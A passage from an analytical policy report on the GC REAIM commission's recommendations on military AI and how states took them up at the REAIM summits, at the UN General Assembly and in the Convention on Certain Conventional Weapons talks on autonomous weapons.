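The commissioners say the army should keep testing the system after it enters service, repeating the tests after significant updates and more often if the system learns from its own use. The army should also carry out new legal audits, because the law may change as well as the software. The commissioners do not define a significant update, and neither does HCSS's later proposal for continuous legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

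Finally, designers can make the software's suggestions easier to contest. One technique is to use "defeaters", which are signals from the system, or evidence from outside it, that give an operator a reason to doubt an output. For example, the targeting software might warn that its image is six hours old or that two sources disagree. GC REAIM recommends contestability "when operationally viable", a condition that could rarely be met in a fast battle. Designers can also build in warnings only for problems they foresee. When the software reports high confidence in a wrong output, the officer has to find the contrary evidence elsewhere. Too many warnings are also a problem, because an officer will soon dismiss them.

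After each operation, the army reviews how the system performed and whether people used it as intended. When the army retires the software, it wipes the data and decides whether any parts are safe to reuse.

Few of these steps are new to a professional army. The commissioners often point out that armed forces already review, test and keep records of other equipment. This makes the advice easier to accept, but it also lets a defence ministry reply that it already does all this. The recommendations would be more demanding if they set minimum standards, such as an error rate above which an army must withdraw a targeting system.

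### How firm the recommendations are

The nuclear recommendation is weaker than its heading. In the heading, the commissioners ask states to agree "at a legally binding level", but in the explanation that follows, they treat either national policy declarations or an international agreement as enough. A policy declaration does not normally bind a state in law, and the next government can withdraw it. The commissioners may have wanted to give nuclear powers an easier first step, but then they should have presented the declaration as that step and a treaty as the goal.

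The recommendation is also narrower than some members wanted. In the GC REAIM submission to the UN, several commissioners and experts called the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications a red line. The final recommendation covers only the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. AI could still process the radar data used to warn a president of an attack, and if the warning were false, the president would have only formal control over the decision.

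According to a footnote, France, China, Russia, Britain and the United States have all made commitments on human control. Its two sources are a working paper by France, Britain and the United States and a news report on an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents. Neither source appears to cover Russia.

For military AI as a whole, GC REAIM offers states two options. They could negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves details for later, or develop non-binding rules ("soft law") with a mechanism to help states carry them out. Starting with soft law is reasonable when a treaty is out of reach, but the commissioners do not say which option they prefer, so a diplomat who opposes binding rules can cite the same page as one who wants them.

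The commissioners' most specific idea for a treaty, which is not among the core recommendations, is a binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. The commissioners think that agreement succeeded because it dealt with one route to a war that neither side wanted. The comparison works well for drones that meet at sea or in the air, but less well for software inside a headquarters, because the other side cannot see the software and may not know that an incident has happened.

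The Commission does not itself call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It says existing humanitarian law already outlaws any AI system that is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering, or does widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The commissioners note growing support for a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some systems and regulate others. They also quote a UN advisory body that wanted a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. But they recommend neither position, and conclude only that work on the subject should continue, including with the UN and the Red Cross.

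This can hardly be an oversight, since Russell and O'Connell had both argued for bans in articles that the report cites. Disagreement among the members is a more likely reason. Zena Assaad, one of the three experts who reviewed the text throughout, interviewed Romansky about the report in the podcast episode *Responsible by design*, and they discussed how hard it is to reach consensus among such different people. A ban is also difficult to define. More than 40 states have deployed ship-mounted guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles autonomously, some of them since the 1980s, and a ban on every autonomous weapon would include those guns.

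### The evidence behind the text

The commissioners are more cautious about the benefits of AI in GC REAIM's final report than in its earlier submission to the UN. In the submission, they said that AI could make targeting more precise and so potentially reduce harm to civilians, but in the report they concede that there is currently little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets does so. This matters because reducing civilian deaths is one of the main arguments for such systems. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the benefit is absent, since armed forces rarely publish the data that would settle the matter, but it puts the burden of proof on those who promise the benefit.

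The commissioners go further and write that evidence shows repeated failures to meet humanitarian law in practice, including the misclassification of civilians. That may well be right, but neither source they cite is an obvious one for what happened on a battlefield. One is a legal chapter by Viveros, one of the commissioners, and the other is a review of national AI policies by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also commented on the draft.

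The commissioners also overstate the evidence when they write that it "has been established" that autonomous weapon systems have a "war bias". The study they cite tested how language models playing heads of state escalate in military and diplomatic decisions. That is weak evidence about other kinds of systems, such as a munition that homes in on radar signals.

These lapses stand out because the Commission itself warned against assessing AI on unverified claims or on what systems could "potentially do". Yet much of its own discussion of risks and opportunities describes what AI could or may do. Some of this is unavoidable with a new technology, and the commissioners label the most extreme case, a general AI that escapes human control, as speculative. None of the core recommendations deals with that case directly.

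### Criticism and replies

In October 2025, HCSS acknowledged that critics faulted the REAIM summits, part of the same process as the Commission, for lacking the inclusiveness and formal legitimacy of the UN, and that the summits had not yet created lasting institutions. It replied that different forums can do different jobs if they coordinate, and that the Commission's report could give them a common base of knowledge. HCSS also warned that overlapping initiatives could deepen divisions. The Commission's own plans would need a good deal of coordination, since they include a permanent dialogue, an expert network, a scientific panel for military AI and possibly a convention.

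RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) raises a more practical objection. RSIS is a school of international studies in Singapore, and one of the Commission's experts, Michael Raska, works there. The commentary notes that three of the five core recommendations (the nuclear agreement, the dialogue and the expert network) are missing from the next summit's outcome document, and suggests they may not have appealed to states. Nuclear powers do not want conditions on their arsenals, and new forums cost money.

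A recommendation can be right even if governments reject it, but the Commission needed governments to agree because its mandate was to help norms develop. The omissions are weak evidence against the suspicion that ministries dictated the report, since Spain commented on the draft and then hosted the summit that left out those three recommendations.

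## What states did with the recommendations at the summits and the United Nations

Governments have adopted the Commission's vocabulary more readily than its proposals for binding rules and new institutions. The A Coruña summit in February 2026 was the first to follow the Commission's report. The summit's outcome document uses the phrase "responsible by design" but does not mention nuclear weapons, and fewer states endorsed it than either of the earlier summ documents. By October, a UN resolution had included one of the proposals the A Coruña document left out, a regular dialogue between states.

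### Three summits and their documents

In 2021 the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, and the first summit, held in The Hague, was the result, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). South Korea co-hosted the summit in February 2023, and about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended.

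Their Call to Action covers military AI in general and is not a treaty. Its endorsers acknowledge that AI offers armed forces great opportunities and carries risks that nobody can yet foresee. They agree that people remain accountable for decisions, and they promise appropriate safeguards, human oversight and the sharing of good practice. Most armies could probably sign it without changing anything they do. At the same summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced the Commission.

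The second document, the Blueprint for Action, followed in Seoul in September 2024 (REAIM, 2024). It lists uses of AI that may deserve particular attention, including weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and cyber operations. Endorsers also called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This seems to include the early-warning analysis behind such decisions. The Commission's recommendation a year later called for a firmer legal form but left that analysis out.

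The Commission had met only once before the summit, so it could have had little influence on the Blueprint. The Blueprint only acknowledges the Commission's establishment in a list of other initiatives.

The Pathways to Action of February 2026 are more practical. In them, REAIM invites states to give operators a structured training phase before they use a system in operations, to test systems for defined uses, and to keep audit trails with a way of reporting incidents. Each government might also appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" or similar official. The document also covers the possibility that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could develop faster than the methods for checking it. But many of the verbs are soft ("consider", "encourage", "promote"), and states need to share information only where national security allows.

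Besides its secretariat role, HCSS held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, on the day before the A Coruña summit (HCSS, 2026). Participants applied a RACI matrix, a management tool, to military AI. For each task, the matrix shows who does the work, who answers for it, who must give advice and who only needs to know. For an update to targeting software, these might be the supplier, the head of the army's programme, a legal adviser and the unit in the field. Filling in the matrix soon exposes any task that nobody answers for, which a general promise of accountability does not.

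Five commissioners then presented their report to the full summit, and the Commission held a closed meeting of experts. HCSS lists seven governments as taking part in that meeting. All seven endorsed the Pathways, and four (Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain) had commented on the Commission's draft. The meeting may have helped to work out details, but it did not test whether the ideas could persuade sceptics.

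### Who endorsed them

| Document | Number of endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | About 60 in reports on 16 February 2023; 58 in the later count | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | About 60 in reports on 10 September 2024; 63 in the later count | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | 35 on 5 February 2026; 40 by 26 February; 45 by July | No | No |

Sources disagree about whether China signed in 2023 because a later news report conflated two summits. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the endorsers of both earlier summits as "excluding China", which is true only of Seoul. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters from The Hague that China had signed, as did Courthouse News. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’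 for AI use in military; China opts out*, also counted China among the 2023 endorsers and reported that it refused in Seoul.

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 states behind the Pathways. Roughly two-thirds are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Pakistan, Kenya and Chile. India, Israel and Russia are not listed. Neither are Poland and the three Baltic states, although Finland, which also borders Russia, is listed.

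Some delegates told Reuters that support had fallen because tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear being bound by them when their adversaries are not. Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher who had advised the Commission, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned, after some of the momentum had gone, and amid concern that the United States might annex Greenland.

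Afina's explanation fits the later evidence best. In October 2026, 171 states supported a UN resolution on the same subject, which means few governments can have objected to the subject itself. But the resolution mainly provides for more talks, whereas the Pathways describe what a defence ministry should do. As Sweijs and Romansky's conditions for a successful norm had suggested, states are less willing to sign a promise when it includes the details that would make it easier to check. The quarrel with Washington probably mattered too, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

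### What remained of the Commission's recommendations

RSIS counted two core recommendations that the Pathways includes and three that it omits. The text broadly supports this count, although it faintly reflects two of the three omitted.

| The Commission's recommendation | What the Pathways contain |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on law and ethics, in enough detail to identify unlawful uses | A call to respect applicable law, without identifying unlawful uses |
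| Agree in binding form on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Guarantee human responsibility through national policies | Training, testing, legal reviews, audit trails and clear chains of command |
| Set up a permanent dialogue | A request to "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry |
| Create an expert network | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts |

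RSIS slightly overstates how far states have adopted the first recommendation. The commissioners wanted states to work out what the law means for particular uses of AI, and a promise to obey "applicable" law does not do that. The third recommendation has had the most success, though a state that only considers risk assessments has not guaranteed anything.

On nuclear weapons, RSIS supports its explanation with the vote on General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 2025, which addresses the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Their reluctance is a good explanation for the lack of a binding agreement, but it doesn't fully explain why the Pathways don't mention the subject at all. The United States had endorsed the non-binding sentence in Seoul, and France and Britain have accepted human control in their own statements. The drafters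 could have repeated the Seoul wording, and leaving it out made the Pathways weaker than the Seoul document on the most dangerous use of AI.

The hubs and directories in the Pathways would probably cost less than the Commission's expert network. But they would have no common centre, so a country that needed advice would still have to find the right hub or directory.

It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the Commission. HCSS cites the mention of the report in the Pathways as proof of a "direct contribution" to international policy. The Pathways "take note of" the report, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They also single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, and that phrase is probably the Commission's clearest influence on the text. The Blueprint had already included human responsibility, testing, training and legal reviews a year before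 the Commission reported.

Some readers have also credited the commissioners with more than they proposed. At a UN event on GC REAIM's report in October 2025, Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, listed a ban on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously among the report's red lines. The commissioners had only quoted another body's call for such a ban.

### The other places where states negotiate

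The summits are one of several overlapping efforts, which differ in who takes part and what they cover.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | States, companies, academics and civil society; 85 states in 2026 | All military AI | No |
| Political Declaration | States that join an American initiative; 45 in November 2023 | Military AI and autonomy | No |
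| General Assembly resolutions | All UN members | All military AI | No |
| Geneva exchange, June 2026 | UN members and non-governmental organisations | All military AI | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 member states | Autonomous weapons only | States have not settled this |

The United States proposed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy around the time of the first summit. China preferred to work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In November 2023, Wang reported that 45 countries, not including China, had joined the declaration, which contains ten measures. Its content resembles that of the REAIM documents, but the United States leads it, so a government that distrusts Washington has a reason to stay out even if it likes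 the text.

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly, where they sponsored resolution 79/239 in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in December 2025. UNIDIR considers the first a landmark because it called for an examination of military AI beyond weapon systems. Until then, UN discussion had concentrated on autonomous weapons. The second resolution convened three days of informal talks in Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it also required a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

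Those talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the participants broadly agreed only that more talks would be useful.

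India, which is not listed among the states behind the Pathways, argued in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. The Blueprint uses almost the same words. India also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. It evidently accepts much of REAIM's vocabulary without wanting to endorse REAIM's documents.

South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee adopted a third Korean-Dutch resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in support. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI.

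This is the closest that states have come to the Commission's fourth recommendation. The Commission may have helped build support for the idea, but the UN Secretary-General had already recommended a similar dialogue in his report of June 2025, three months before the Commission published its own.

### Autonomous weapons

Of the forums in the table, only the CCW might produce binding rules, and it covers the narrowest subject. In September 2026 its expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed by consensus on a report about lethal autonomous weapons. HCSS later criticised the report's gaps on manufacturers. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, describes the report as a definition of such weapons and a first step towards treaty talks.

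States made concessions to reach consensus. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text heavily in the last 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the two countries' exact roles are uncertain. If it is accurate, they removed one of the few phrases that an engineer could have turned into a test.

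The convention's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Secretary-General António Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

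In the early hours of 21 November, the states agreed to start drafting an "instrument" over the next two years. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots described it as the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because the states are moving to drafting after years of discussion but have not said whether the instrument should be a treaty or a declaration.

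The General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states, but its resolutions are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, though the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

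### Criticism of the summits

The most common complaint is that the documents are voluntary. Experts quoted in Sterling's 2023 report noted that the Call to Action was not binding and did not address drones that could kill without human intervention. After the third summit, Ermert (2026) still called binding rules "a pipe dream" in *Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three documents provides for inspections or penalties, so a state that ignores its promises risks little more than embarrassment.

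UNIDIR describes the summits and the Political Declaration as "incubators" for policy, and the record supports this. The two governments that started REAIM took its broad view of military AI to the General Assembly, where it gained far more supporters than any summit document had. So far, though, this has led only to more discussion. Song defends the gradual approach on the grounds that technology advances faster than policy, but that could also be a reason to hurry.

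The summits may also have drawn attention away from a treaty. The Dutch parliament asked for work on one, but the result was a conference on a wider subject, which let ministers show progress without confronting the states that oppose a ban. Yet the Netherlands went on to chair the expert group that produced the September text. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed the November outcome on the military powers, particularly Russia and the United States. There is little reason to think either would have accepted a ban without REAIM.

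At the June exchange, the British charity Privacy International (2026) argued that human rights law already binds states throughout the life of an AI system, in peace and in war. If so, a voluntary promise to respect that law adds no obligation and may make an existing duty look optional. Defenders of such promises can reply that states still have to turn the law into instructions for engineers and officers. The practical paragraphs of the Pathways are more useful for that than the general ones.

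The word "responsible" causes a different problem, because it can suggest that armed forces should adopt AI and that the only question is how. The summits and their documents give this reading some support. Companies showed their products in a hall at the first summit, and the Blueprint's endorsers stressed that work on responsible AI must not hamper research and innovation. The Pathways open by stating that military AI can improve the protection of civilians. They cite the Commission's report but omit its finding that there was little evidence that AI used to identify targets improves this protection.

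Brekelmans answered that adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly "go hand-in-hand", because Russia and China are moving fast. This is partly an argument for adoption, so it won't satisfy anyone who doubts that armies should use AI to find targets at all. But Klare notes that American forces already used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Systems already in use need rules, whatever one thinks of the decision to buy them.

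The United States used Maven in Iran, but it did not endorse the Pathways and stayed away from the June exchange. China's absence is just as serious. But RSIS argues that the Netherlands and South Korea, the middle powers that created REAIM, can continue to sustain it. Such countries also have influence as customers. The Pathways include a recommendation that states put testing requirements into their procurement, so an American company that wants a Dutch or Japanese contract might have to meet them. Those requirements would not bind the Pentagon or the Chinese army, and they would work only if enough buyers asked for the same tests.

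### Whether the summits and the Commission continue

The Pathways refer to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but according to RSIS, the third summit ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth in 2027. RSIS thinks the choice of host would show how much political will the middle powers have, and suggests that another summit should move from drafting documents to implementing safeguards.

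The Commission's main task ended with its report, but its members appeared under its name at the A Coruña summit, and HCSS still described itself as the Commission's secretariat in February 2026. HCSS's account of the summit doesn't mention a new term for the Commission or a second report.

The UN dialogue could take over part of the summits' purpose. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes the June exchange as a possible basis for one permanent forum, but says the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers will probably get in the way. A UN forum would include many more states, but companies would probably have a smaller part in it, so a fourth summit would still be useful if its hosts were willing to use it for work like the RACI workshop, with an army and its supplier deciding together who answers for the next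 software update.
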